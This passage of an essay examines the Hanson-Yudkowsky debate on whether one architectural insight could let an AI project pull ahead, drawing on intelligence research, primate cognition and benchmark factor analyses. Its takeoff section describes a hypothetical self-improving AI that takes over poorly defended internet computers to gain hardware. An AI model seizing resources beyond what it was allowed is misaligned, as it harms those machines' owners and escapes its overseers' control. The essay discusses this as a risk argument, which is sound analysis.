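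The first of Hanson's two good replies would be that a brain, unlike a laptop, stores what it learns in its connections. Differences in wiring between adults may partly reflect what they have studied and practised, in which case he could reasonably call them content. Nearly all the network studies scanned people only once, so they cannot distinguish wiring that makes people learn well from wiring that results from learning.

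The other reply is that the measured differences are small. Hanson doubted that one or two changes could make a mind vastly more powerful. In the largest study, the wiring differences that researchers can measure independently of brain volume predict about 3% of the variance in g, and they are spread over hundreds of connections. The genetic differences are spread over at least as many variants, most of them worth a fraction of an IQ point. Better measurements will probably raise the 3%, since UK Biobank's tests are short and its scans are crude. But if high scorers do have a better architecture, it seems to consist of many small adjustments to a design that everyone shares.

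## What separates humans from chimpanzees, and would g reveal it?

Even if high and low scorers share one design, that design could still be what makes humans powerful. Yudkowsky's stronger argument for undiscovered insights is about this shared design. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours, yet they have no science, cities or writing. Correlations between people's test scores are poor evidence about what causes this difference between the species, because they depend only on how people differ from one another.

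### What factor analysis misses

Suppose every benchmark test has a loading of 0.9 on the general factor in the office with a hundred identical laptops running at different speeds. Any two tests then correlate at 0.81.

A second office has laptops with the same range of clock speeds but a newer chip that does twice as much work per tick. All the scores double, and so do the differences between laptops, which makes the variances and covariances four times as large. These factors of four cancel in the correlation, which is still 0.81. A statistician who saw only the correlations could not tell which office had the better chip.

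IQ scores have the same limitation, since their average is set at 100 whatever the average person can do. Scores for other species are often relative to the group's own average too. *Corpus callosum microstructure in chimpanzees (pan troglodytes)* (2025), a study of the fibres joining the two halves of the brain, uses 99 chimpanzees' results on 13 tasks, standardised and then averaged. The average chimpanzee scores about zero on this scale and the average person scores 100 on an IQ test, but we can't use these numbers to work out how far apart their abilities are.

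Borsboom and colleagues (2009) explain in *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology* that findings about differences between people are true only of those differences. If genes account for 80% of the variance in height, it doesn't follow that a man two metres tall owes 1.6 metres to his genes. The relation between two variables within each person can even be the opposite of the relation across people. Coffee might make everyone who drinks it more neurotic, even if the people who drink the most are less neurotic than average. *Intelligence IS Cognitive Flexibility* (2022) calls it "logically untenable" to assume that theories about differences in intelligence between people also describe what happens within one person.

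This weakens the inference from g to architecture. Even if a single cause produced the whole positive manifold, that cause would have to vary from person to person, and g would not measure how good the machinery all people share is. But the same point limits Hanson's reply. He may be right that high scorers have no feature that low scorers lack, but both groups could still have a feature that chimpanzees lack and that accounts for most of what people can do.

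If computers did graphics and arithmetic on separate chips with unrelated speeds, graphics scores would not correlate with arithmetic scores. A strong general factor therefore suggests either that tasks share parts or that something makes the separate parts good or bad together. In the *Partial Transcript*, Yudkowsky compares the mind to a body with one big heart instead of a hundred little ones. Factor analysis gives some evidence about whether mental tasks rely on one shared part or many separate ones, but none about how well the human version works compared with a chimpanzee's.

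### Two explanations of human dominance

In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Yudkowsky argued that humans and chimpanzees separated about five million years ago, too recently for evolution to have built major new machinery. Chimpanzees have almost the same brain areas as we do, though some are smaller. He thought they might also have few or none of one kind of neuron, but he probably meant von Economo neurons, which chimpanzees do have. He called human intelligence "the last layer of icing on the cake", but no animal without it can compete with people in any science. He argued that if evolution gained so much from a small change, an engineer might gain as much from another.

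He credited this to architecture but did not clearly separate better organisation from greater size. He said that our brains are about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, but that four chimpanzees cannot compete with one human. Typical volumes are about 1,350 and 400 cubic centimetres, so the ratio is nearer 3.4. Because size is a resource parameter rather than part of the architecture, the comparison supports his view only if size and culture cannot explain the gap.

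In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson attributes the difference between humans and chimpanzees to accumulated culture. He says that language made human culture more precise and portable, and that free hands and wider ranges gave people more use for it. He thinks culture has a threshold, bringing only minor benefits until there is enough to support it. Once humans passed that threshold, chimpanzees could not copy or complement them well enough to share the gains, whereas societies that came late to farming and industry could. He adds that whatever appeared first in humans made the population they could support grow faster, but did not immediately make it larger.

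Hanson had a separate explanation for why chimpanzees don't do simple jobs. He thought they were clever enough but refused to take orders, as most animals do. A chimpanzee might work well for a few hours, he told the audience, and then go crazy the following week and smash everything. Yudkowsky asked whether domesticated chimpanzees would make good scientists. Hanson answered that many jobs in a laboratory don't need much intelligence, and Yudkowsky suggested journal editing. (A man in the audience objected that his wife was a journal editor.)

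### Apes and toddlers on the same tests

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) compared 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been using language for about a year but had not started school. The researchers gave all three groups sixteen tasks. Ten were about the physical world, such as following a hidden reward when its container moved, and six were social, such as learning a solution by watching someone else. If humans differed from other apes only in having more general intelligence, the children should have done better on both kinds of task by about the same amount.

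On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees both got about 68% right, and orangutans got about 59%. Chimpanzees were better than the children at using a stick to reach a reward and at adding quantities. On the social tasks, the children got about 74% right and the apes got 33 to 36%. This fits Hanson's explanation, since children already seem ahead of apes in the skills needed to absorb culture before they have absorbed much of it.

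The experimenters were human, however, so the apes had to interpret the gestures and gaze of another species. The age difference is a bigger problem. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, much older than the children, who still had most of their development ahead of them. Equal scores on the physical tasks are therefore weak evidence that the two species reason about objects equally well.

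The tests may also be poor at detecting large differences between species. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* (2020) reports that researchers have given all or part of the battery to ten other primate species and four kinds of parrot. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that the results of 18 macaques and baboons were largely comparable to those of the apes. *The lemur baseline* (2020) reports no significant difference in social scores among seven species, from mouse lemurs to chimpanzees. On the physical tasks, the apes did better than mouse lemurs and ring-tailed lemurs, but only chimpanzees did better than ruffed lemurs.

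A mouse lemur's brain weighs about 2 grams and a chimpanzee's nearly 400. If a two-hundredfold difference in brain size has so little effect on the scores, equal scores for children and chimpanzees are weak evidence of what a threefold difference can do. Ravens, with brains of about 15 grams, also performed much like great apes, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020).

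### More of the same brain

Neuron counts suggest that the human brain is largely an enlarged primate brain. In 2009 Frederico Azevedo, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues dissolved the brains of four men into a uniform liquid and counted the cell nuclei in samples. They estimated that a human brain has 86 billion neurons, about 16 billion of them in the cortex, which is roughly what we would expect of a primate brain that size. In 2016 Christine Collins and colleagues counted 3.7 billion neurons in one half of a chimpanzee's cortex, or about 7.4 billion in the whole, which is a little under half the human number.

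Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, argue that this kind of growth is the main source of human abilities. They use "information capacity" to mean how much information a mind can store and pass between its systems in a given time. They reject "silver bullet" theories, which credit one special ability such as grammar, imitation or understanding other minds. Apes have simple versions of all of these abilities, and a special ability for grammar would not explain why humans are also better at remembering where they saw a picture.

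Differences in learning and memory appear on very simple tasks. In one, the animal must pick the odd object out of three to find food:

| Learner | Average trials to reach 90% correct |
|---|---|
| Children aged 6 | 96 |
| Children aged 3–5 | 203 |
| Chimpanzees | 2,208 |
| Monkeys | 3,508 |

Cantlon and Piantadosi say that the younger children needed a fifth as many trials as chimpanzees, but these averages imply about an eleventh. Language shows a similar gap. A child and a bonobo were both trained from three months of age. When testing began, at about age two, the child's utterances averaged 1.91 meaningful units and the bonobo's averaged 1.15. Nine months later the child's average had risen to 3.19, while the bonobo's was still 1.15. The bonobo understood much longer sentences than he produced, but had trouble with requests to fetch two things at once.

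In this theory, a small increase in capacity could have a large effect. Someone who can remember only three items sees A, B, A and has no reason to expect another B, but a fourth item shows that AB repeats. Cantlon and Piantadosi simulated this by comparing sequences with the shortest computer programs that could generate them. For short sequences, the program was usually no shorter than the sequence, so even a perfect learner could do no better than memorise it. Once the learner could use more than four or five items, some rules became shorter than the data, and the learner could apply them to new cases.

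Chimpanzees seem to be close to this threshold or past it. After a year of practice at touching briefly flashed numerals in order, they did about as well as people when there were five numerals. With six, they got 65% right and people got 80%. The theory also uses a proof that computers with very little memory, relative to the length of the input, can recognise only the simplest patterns. That proof is about how memory must grow with the length of the input, but every brain has a fixed size, so the proof is closer to an analogy than to evidence.

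Newer studies of apes support the claim of continuity. In 2025 Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues reported that chimpanzees changed their minds about where food was when they received stronger evidence. In 2026 Amalia Bastos and Christopher Krupenye reported that a bonobo named Kanzi could track pretend juice as an experimenter "poured" it between cups. These findings shorten the list of abilities unique to humans, but do not show that capacity explains the remaining gap.

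Other evidence suggests that size isn't enough. Among people, brain volume correlates with IQ at about 0.25. If the standard deviation of volume is about 130 cubic centimetres, a chimpanzee's brain is 7.3 standard deviations below the human average. Extending the human relation in a straight line gives:

7.3 × 0.25 × 15 = 27 IQ points below average

Extrapolating from the correlation between brain size and IQ in humans, a person with a chimpanzee-sized brain would have an IQ of 73, or 56 even if the correlation were 0.4. People with such scores can talk, and many can read, so the gap between the species is far larger than differences in brain size among humans would predict. Either brain size has a much steeper effect below the human range, or something else changed too.

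Some people with severe primary microcephaly have brains not much larger than a chimpanzee's, and although they have intellectual disabilities, many learn to speak. This makes the second possibility more likely. Pilot whales are a problem for theories based on neuron counts. In 2014 Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated that these whales have about 37 billion neurons in the cortex, more than twice as many as humans have. How neurons are connected, and what a growing brain can learn from others, must also matter.

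### Genes that almost everyone has

Geneticists have found several changes that enlarged the human cortex. The gene ARHGAP11B arose after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, when part of an older gene was duplicated. In 2015 Marta Florio and colleagues found that it increases the number of cells that produce neurons. When they added it to mouse embryos, some of the normally smooth brains began to fold. Michael Heide and colleagues put it into marmoset fetuses in 2020, and the cortex grew larger. In 2025 Jing Liu and colleagues gave mice the human version of HARE5, a stretch of DNA that helps control a nearby gene, and the mice's brains grew about 6.5% larger.

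Other changes affected the wiring. The gene SRGAP2C slows the development of connections between neurons. Ewoud Schmidt and colleagues reported in 2021 that mice with this gene formed more connections within the cortex and were better at learning to tell textures apart. James Rilling and colleagues found in 2008 that a bundle of fibres important for language reaches much further into the side of the brain in humans than in chimpanzees. Yudkowsky could reasonably count both changes as architecture, but they are modest adjustments to existing parts, and nobody has measured how much either contributes to human abilities.

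These genes illustrate why g does not reveal what people have in common. Even a genome-wide study of everyone alive would find no association between IQ and a gene that they all carried in the same form. Researchers can learn about such genes from the rare people who lack them or have extra copies. The NOTCH2NL genes, which also increase the number of neurons, lie beside a part of chromosome 1 that is missing in a few people, who tend to have small heads, and duplicated in a few others, who tend to have large ones. But that part of the chromosome contains other genes, so NOTCH2NL may not be responsible for all of the difference in head size.

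### How culture could take off

Human brains reached roughly their modern size at least 300,000 years ago, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. Something besides brain size must explain most of what people have achieved since then. Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, argues that human brilliance comes from sharing information across communities and generations (*What Makes Humans Smart?*, Harvard Magazine, 2023).

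A simple model shows how Hanson's threshold could work. Suppose each generation keeps a fraction r of the skills it inherits, finds ten new skills by luck, and finds further skills by building on those it inherited, at a rate of 0.05 for each one:

skills in the next generation = (r + 0.05) × skills now + 10

If r is 0.80, the number of skills levels off at 10 ÷ 0.15, or about 67. If r is 0.90, it levels off at 200. At 0.96 the multiplier is 1.01, and the number of skills never stops growing. Growth is slow at first. Once there are many skills, their number grows by about 1% per generation, doubling about every 70 generations. A small improvement in keeping skills therefore brings little immediate benefit but can eventually make the number of skills keep growing instead of levelling off, much as Hanson described.

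Experiments suggest that humans are much better than chimpanzees at keeping and building on skills. In 2012, Lewis Dean and colleagues gave a puzzle box with three stages, each building on the one before, to groups of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys, and three- and four-year-old children. After 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage, and no capuchin ever did. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children reached it within two and a half hours. The children taught and copied one another and shared their rewards.

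Chimpanzees do have some of this ability. In 2024 Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues reported that 66 chimpanzees failed to work out a puzzle box in three months, but 14 learned to solve it after the researchers trained a few others to demonstrate. Hanson's description, "not enough" culture, seems fair.

But this doesn't explain why humans keep skills better. Dean and colleagues emphasised teaching, copying and generosity. Cantlon and Piantadosi think the longer puzzles simply require more memory, and that learning from others is especially demanding because the learner has to follow someone else's pace. On their account, greater capacity made human culture possible. Hanson would then be right about what produced most human achievements, but Yudkowsky would still be right that a modest change in the brain came first.

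Group size can affect how well people maintain and improve technology, even when their brains are the same. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of two to sixteen men design virtual arrowheads and fishing nets. Larger groups were better at preserving the complicated net design and more likely to improve it. This supports Hanson's view that community size matters as well as individual ability.

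His explanation of why chimpanzees don't do human work is only partly convincing. Their lack of domestication may explain why they don't sweep floors, but not why a willing ape can't learn what an ordinary ten-year-old can. Farmers in Thailand train macaques to pick coconuts, so a cooperative primate can do some useful jobs. But Kanzi, whom Yudkowsky mentioned in the debate as a chimpanzee, grew up among people and worked with them willingly, and his language remained far simpler than an adult human's. Dogs have been domesticated for more than 10,000 years and take orders very well, but that hasn't made them capable of science.

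The threshold also weakens Yudkowsky's inference from the human case. In the model, raising r from 0.94 to 0.96 turns a fixed stock of skills into one that grows forever, but raising it again to 0.98 only makes the growth faster. If humans pulled ahead because they crossed such a threshold, the size of their lead is poor evidence that another small change would have an equally large effect. The gap between humans and chimpanzees shows that at least one such change existed. Hanson asked in the debate how many more there could be, and Yudkowsky thought an AI project might need only one or two.

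### General factors across species

A group that includes several species can reveal differences in design that a study of one species would miss. Suppose verbal and spatial tests are uncorrelated within each of two species, but one species scores four standard deviations higher on both. With equal numbers of each, the gap adds 2² = 4 to the variance of each test and to their covariance:

correlation in the mixed group = 4 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.8

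The mixed group has a strong general factor, although neither species has one. Conversely, each species could have a strong g of its own even if, for example, one is better on average at spatial tasks and the other at social ones.

In 2011 Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland looked for a general factor in the differences between 62 primate species. They counted published reports of innovation, social learning, tool use, deception and the extraction of hidden food, and adjusted for how much researchers had studied each species. One factor accounted for about 65% of the variance, and species with larger brains tended to score higher on it. The data are crude, since observers may be quicker to report a clever act by an ape than by a lemur. But Robert Deaner and colleagues pooled laboratory results in 2006 and also found that some kinds of primate do consistently better than others across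 different tasks.

Differences within a species can have a different structure from differences between species. In 2010 Herrmann and colleagues analysed the individual scores of their chimpanzees and children. Both species had a factor for spatial tasks. The chimpanzees had one other factor, while the children had separate factors for physical and social tasks. The children's large average advantage on social tasks did not affect these factors, because the researchers analysed each species separately.

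The factor across species is closer to what Yudkowsky needed, because it reflects what whole species can do. It is also evidence that we don't live in a world where twenty species each excel at something different. But it is related to brain size, so it could reflect a resource as easily as an architecture. Reader and his colleagues also left humans out, so their factor cannot show whether our ancestors gained their lead by moving further along the same scale as other primates or by changing in some other way.

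## Do AI systems show a general factor, and what causes it?

Researchers have also run factor analyses on AI systems, mostly language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next and can then answer questions. In these analyses, models take the place of people, and benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with known answers) take the place of mental tests. If models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on all the others, their scores form a positive manifold, as human test scores do.

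The causes of a general factor in AI systems' scores should be much easier to find than the causes of g in humans, because engineers can train two models that differ almost only in size or almost only in design. Nobody can do this with people.

### One factor or several?

The first studies disagreed about how many factors there are. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. The correlations between tasks were mostly positive, averaging 0.56, and three factors accounted for 82% of the variance. The team, which included Andrew Conway, who had helped develop process overlap theory, interpreted the factors as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting ordinary text). They concluded that the abilities of language models "are not monolithic".

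But correlations among their three factors ranged from 0.22 to 0.51, so there could be a general factor above them, as there is above Thurstone's seven abilities. Twenty-nine AI models is also a very small sample for 27 tasks, and the three-factor model fitted the data poorly.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a strong general factor in the scores of 591 models on twelve tests. It accounted for 66% of the variance. The correlations between tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. They had expected four broad abilities below the general factor but found only one, which combined knowledge and reading.

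Some of this strength comes from the tests. Many were very long, and models don't get tired, so the scores contained little measurement error. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63. None of the twelve tests measured spatial ability, and Ilić and Gignac removed some questions that did not correlate positively with the rest of their test.

In 2024 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues used principal components analysis to reduce the benchmark scores of about a hundred public models to a few components, which they then used to predict how models would do on other tasks. Three components accounted for about 97% of the variance, and the first alone for roughly 80%. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, repeated the procedure with 4,395 models and nineteen difficult reasoning and language tasks, leaving out one task at a time. The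 first component always accounted for at least 73% of the variance.

Newer studies disagree on the number of factors. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) splits broad factors such as reasoning into several narrower skills, whereas *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor on which every benchmark loads above 0.76. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found an even more dominant component in a small group of well-known models. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed answers to individual questions instead of total scores and preferred a model with one general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark.

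| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From Benchmarks to Skills* | 60 | 44 | several skills |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | one factor, 75% of variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | one component, 90% of variance |
| Hardy and colleagues | over 4,000 | 6 | a general factor and six specific ones |

The study with the most tests found the most factors, much as larger batteries did with people. *ADELE technical blog* attributes the earlier disagreement partly to sets of tests that cover too few of the relevant abilities. When Hardy and colleagues shuffled the questions so that each "benchmark" was a random mixture, the more flexible factor models could still fit well, so a good fit does not show that the benchmarks measure the abilities they are named after.

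### Epoch's single dimension

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was only slightly higher for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks (0.79), than for pairs in different categories, such as mathematics and programming (0.68).

Because of this agreement, Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Few models have scores on all 41, but when the same models have scores on two benchmarks, those scores show which one is harder. Models that do better on harder benchmarks get a higher index.

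A single number predicts most models' benchmark scores well, but it doesn't explain all the variation between them. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that the first principal component accounts for about half of the variance, well below Krakauer's 90%, probably because Epoch AI's benchmarks are more varied. Even half may be too high, because many scores were missing and Epoch AI filled each gap using the five most similar models, which can reinforce a pattern already in the data.

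The second component separated models that were good at long computer-based tasks from models that were good at vision and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest scores on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. This component was only borderline significant, but it fits Anthropic's known emphasis on programming and other practical work.

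### A population of relatives

The sample sizes in these studies are misleading. Hardy and colleagues point out that many models on public leaderboards are altered copies of a small number of base models, made, for example, by training a base model further, merging it with another model or compressing it to run on a cheaper computer. A sample made up mostly of such copies is much less informative than one with the same number of independently developed models.

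In the extreme case, a leaderboard might contain hundreds of slightly different copies of only two base models. If one base model were better at everything, every pair of benchmarks would correlate at nearly 1. Ilić and Gignac tried to avoid this problem by removing near-duplicates and models with similar names, which reduced their sample from 3,862 to 591. The results hardly changed, but models with different names can still come from the same base.

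The age of the models is another problem, since newer ones are better at most things. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks spanning many years will correlate more strongly for this reason. Testing two very different species together also makes test scores correlate more strongly.

Shalizi's argument that psychologists build the positive manifold into their tests is weak for IQ, but a similar argument is much stronger for AI. Few children practise for Wechsler's block patterns, whereas AI companies know which benchmarks their customers look at and can train for all of them. Benchmark makers also respond to the models. Epoch AI suspects that a benchmark gets more attention if the best models do badly on it, so the well-known benchmarks are not a random sample of mental tasks.

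### Controlling for date, size and developer

Krakauer estimated how much each benchmark's scores rise per year and removed that trend. The average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. A model that scores well for its age on one benchmark therefore tends to score well for its age on others, at least among these 19 models.

His evidence that the general factor has recently weakened is less convincing. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four models from late 2024 and 2025, when companies began releasing models that reason at length before they answer. Krakauer admits that four models are too few for a firm conclusion. If four models had random scores on four benchmarks, the first component would account for about 60% of the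 variance on average.

He also subtracted the general component from the scores and found that the remaining correlations were mostly negative, with an average of −0.24. He interprets this as specialisation masked by the general factor. But all five benchmarks contribute almost equally to that component, so each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero. The average correlation between them will then be close to −1 ÷ 4, or −0.25, whatever the models are like. The two clearly positive correlations are more informative. They are between competition mathematics and graduate-level science (0.59), and between school arithmetic and writing short programs (0.53).

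Kearns controlled for model size, measured by the number of parameters (the values learned in training). Removing the part of each score that size predicts lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48 and shrank the largest component by about a fifth.

Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor is mostly a proxy for size. In an ordinary factor analysis of the nineteen tasks, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance. In Kearns's own model, which lets size influence abilities, two large factors replaced it, with 41% and 36%. However, this model also rescales the scores to allow for lucky guesses and for scores leveling off near 100%. When Kearns rescaled the scores but left size out, the two largest factors had 41% and 37%, so the rescaling explains almost all of the split.

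Hardy and colleagues controlled for who submitted each model and what kind of extra training it had received. The submitter accounted for about 9% of the variance in scores, compared with 4% for the model's architecture. With these controls, only one of the models in the top 1% of the leaderboard was still in the top 1% on the general factor, although about 90% of models in the top tenth stayed in the top tenth. The general factor remained, and larger models still scored higher on it.

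The 4% for architecture reflects only variations on the transformer, the basic design that practically all current language models use. It can't be used to estimate how much the transformer itself contributes.

### AI counterparts to the human explanations

Each of Hanson's three explanations has a rough counterpart in AI. The counterparts are only analogies, because companies build models for a purpose, whereas nobody designs a human population.

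Assortative mating would connect separate abilities through ancestry. The closest parallel in AI is that many models descend from the same base model or learn from the same text. Some also learn from another model's answers, a method called distillation. A small model trained this way may gain some of the strong model's ability in mathematics, history and programming together, even if those abilities are unrelated inside the model. Krakauer suggests that overlapping training data might produce the positive manifold. Differences in the quality or amount of data could explain why some models do better than others, but data that every model shares equally cannot.

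A better test would borrow the sibling method from human genetics and compare models that come from the same base. If ancestry caused the whole factor, a model that is better at mathematics than its siblings should be no better at history. Controlling for the submitter, as Hardy and colleagues did, only approximates this test, because one person may submit copies of several base models.

Company strategy could have the same effect as ancestry. Epoch AI distinguishes a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, from a "contingent" one, in which developers must improve each ability separately and do so because customers want all of them. Suppose a company's total spending correlates at 0.8 with its models' scores on every benchmark. Any two benchmarks will then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which happens to be the average in Kearns's data, even if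 progress on one never helps with another. A rich company can improve a dozen abilities at once, whereas mating could produce only very weak correlations among that many human abilities.

Epoch AI takes the difference between Claude and its rivals as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on programming did not by itself make Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics. The amount that companies spend on specialised training data points the same way. If one ability governed everything, they would have less reason to buy separate data for each industry.

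Complementarity corresponds to transfer, in which training on one subject improves performance on another. Some results in the factor studies suggest that some of these links are negative. Burnell and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions were better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at predicting ordinary text (−0.50). Hardy and colleagues found that models set up to take instructions in a chat format did much better on an instruction-following benchmark and worse on one about reasoning through long stories, though the second result was unstable. As in human studies, such comparisons cannot show what caused the differences.

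If a resource causes the general factor, the obvious candidate is computing power, and the best available measure of it in these studies is model size. In Ilić and Gignac's data, parameter count correlated with the general factor at 0.54. If that correlation were entirely causal, size would explain about 29% of the variance in the factor, compared with 6 to 16% for brain volume in people. Most of the gain came below 10 billion parameters.

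If a resource acts through the general factor, it should have little separate effect on particular tests. Model size also fits this pattern, which the proposed causes in humans mostly did not. Hardy and colleagues found a strong, stable relation between size and the general factor, and the only benchmark-specific ability that clearly rose with size was the one for broad academic knowledge. But larger models usually get more training data and come from richer developers, so this is not clear evidence that size is responsible.

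### Changing one thing at a time

Experiments can separate these influences. In one that Ilić and Gignac describe, Rohan Anil and colleagues at Google trained versions of the model PaLM 2 with 3.9 to 16.1 billion parameters and tested them on 27 benchmarks. Performance rose with size, though not by a steady amount on every test, so size has a broad effect when the design stays the same.

But a larger model isn't always better. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a model called Chinchilla with about as much computing power as their earlier model Gopher and essentially the same architecture. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters but learned from more than four times as much text. On a set of 62 varied tasks, it did worse than Gopher on only four, so one change to the balance between size and data improved results on nearly all of them. In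 Hanson's terms, the extra text is closer to content than to a new design, though deciding how to divide the computing power between size and data was also an insight.

Researchers can also change a network's design while keeping its size the same. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network, using the same number of parameters for both. The two predicted the first words of a passage equally well, but transformers were better at predicting later words because they made better use of the preceding text. This is an architectural advantage of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind. The experiment measured only text prediction, so it doesn't show whether the advantage extends equally to mathematics, history and programming.

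Transfer is the easiest of the three to test, and the AI results are more encouraging than those from training people. In 2024 Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues at Cohere compared models trained only on ordinary text with models also trained on computer code. Adding code improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% and general knowledge by up to 4.2%. These gains are modest, but there was no obvious reason for code to help in either area.

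Other training often transfers badly. In 2025, Maggie Huan and colleagues examined more than twenty models with extra training in reasoning and found that most of those that had become better at mathematics had not improved much elsewhere. They then trained one model on mathematics in two ways. Its gains spread to other subjects when the training rewarded correct answers, but it often lost some of its general abilities when it learned to imitate worked solutions.

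The second result matters because g cannot show what would happen if the links between abilities were stronger. Huan and colleagues changed these links by changing the training method while keeping the model and the subject it was trained on constant. Engineers can therefore partly control how much one skill helps another, and controlling it better might improve many abilities at once. But the change came from the training method, not from a new architecture.

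### Weaknesses that models share

Models can show a strong general factor and still have uneven abilities by human standards. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reports that the best model scored 56% on a benchmark in which models rebuild real computer programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. In another benchmark, models play a complicated board game repeatedly to test whether they learn from experience, and Epoch AI had found little evidence that they do. A person who could rebuild such a program would almost certainly get better at a board game with practice. Models released since July may have improved at either task.

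Factor analysis cannot detect a weakness every model shares, just as it cannot detect a strength all people share. The general factor could account for 90% of the variance on other benchmarks while all the models lacked something an ordinary person has. Yudkowsky's hope for large improvements depends on such weaknesses, which a new design might remove. The board game gives some reason to think they exist, but not that a single insight would fix them.

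## Could one AI project gain a decisive edge from a better architecture?

A design that removed a weakness all current models share might let AI systems in general pull ahead of people, as people pulled ahead of chimpanzees. Or it might let the project that found it pull ahead of every other project. Hanson and Yudkowsky often discussed both possibilities at once in 2011, but the motion they debated was about rivalry between projects. If every project could copy the design within a few months, AI could surpass people at everything without any one project dominating the rest.

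In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson predicts superintelligences whose abilities come mainly from content and computing power. He told the Jane Street audience that the disagreement was about how local change would be at the start, not how fast it might eventually become. He said that steadily self-improving software gives no team a lasting advantage unless one team has an insight that makes its software vastly better at self-improvement than everyone else's.

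### Yudkowsky's case for rapid self-improvement

Yudkowsky set out his case in *Hard Takeoff*, a 2008 post that he and Hanson later reprinted in their book of the debate. He started from compound interest, where a bondholder who uses the interest to buy more bonds receives a growing sum each year instead of a fixed one. Human researchers improve their tools and knowledge but keep the same brains. An AI that could rewrite its own thinking procedures would reinvest its gains, because each improvement would make it better at finding the next.

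He thought such a process would either fizzle out or accelerate enormously. Steady growth would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he considered unlikely. He also described ways in which a slowly improving AI might suddenly speed up:

- It might get more hardware. In his example, an AI on a thousand processors has planned changes to itself that will take fifty years to make, and then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet. If ten thousand times the computing power made it only ten times faster, the fifty years would become five, and every later improvement would run on the larger hardware too.

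- It might learn to use the hardware properly. Chips already took two billion steps a second, while neurons fire a couple of hundred times a second at most.

- It might become good enough at AI theory to do the research itself. Yudkowsky expected the real acceleration at this point.

He didn't think anyone could calculate the path, so he predicted only that it would be sudden.

His argument against steady growth assumes that only self-improvement drives progress. Suppose that new researchers and chips would double AI's efficiency every year by themselves, and that each improvement leads to another one half as large. The improvements add up to 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 times the first one, so in the long run efficiency quadruples every year instead of doubling. Growth is faster but still steady, as it is whenever each improvement leads to a smaller one. Steady growth is therefore possible as long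 as people keep adding researchers and chips.

Most of Yudkowsky's case is about speed, which matters here because a project that improved itself fast enough could finish before its rivals copied it.

### Hanson's case for many small innovations

Hanson gave five reasons for thinking that powerful architectural insights are rare:

1. Economists find that most of the value of innovation comes from many small steps. Innovations that are useful in many areas are rarer, and usually need many small supporting ones. Intelligence covers nearly all mental tasks, so an insight that improved all of it should be very rare.

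2. The first human advantage, farming and industry each made growth faster without an immediate jump. Hanson concluded that any improvement in the brain must have worked mainly by helping people spread innovations.

3. Older AI researchers thought that new architectures were nearly always rearrangements of old ones. Hanson had worked in the field for nine years.

4. Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Doug Lenat that could modify itself, soon stopped improving. Lenat decided that it knew too little, and went on to build Cyc, a system with a huge store of facts.

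5. Most successes in AI came when cheaper hardware let people run old methods more vigorously, or when someone combined many small contributions. One of his examples was Watson, IBM's quiz-playing system.

The first reason conflicts with Yudkowsky's view less than it seems to, because he also expected small gains once an AI had made its first few large improvements. A history of small gains is evidence against his view only if it includes the stage at which he expected large ones.

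On the fourth point, Yudkowsky replied that Cyc had failed to take off after fifteen years of collecting facts. Hanson answered that nobody knew how many facts it needed. Language models have since given both positions some support. The models contain far more knowledge than Cyc, and much of their usefulness comes from it, as Hanson expected. But they acquired it from ordinary text by a general learning method, which is closer to the "master trick" for producing content that Yudkowsky proposed.

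Hanson's best historical example was Doug Engelbart, who realised in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. His team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, then lost most of its funding and broke up. Hanson thought such tools also need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought too little of the team's output fed back into its ability to invent. Either explanation fits, because the tools did not improve the programmers' brains.

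### Do the insights need to be large?

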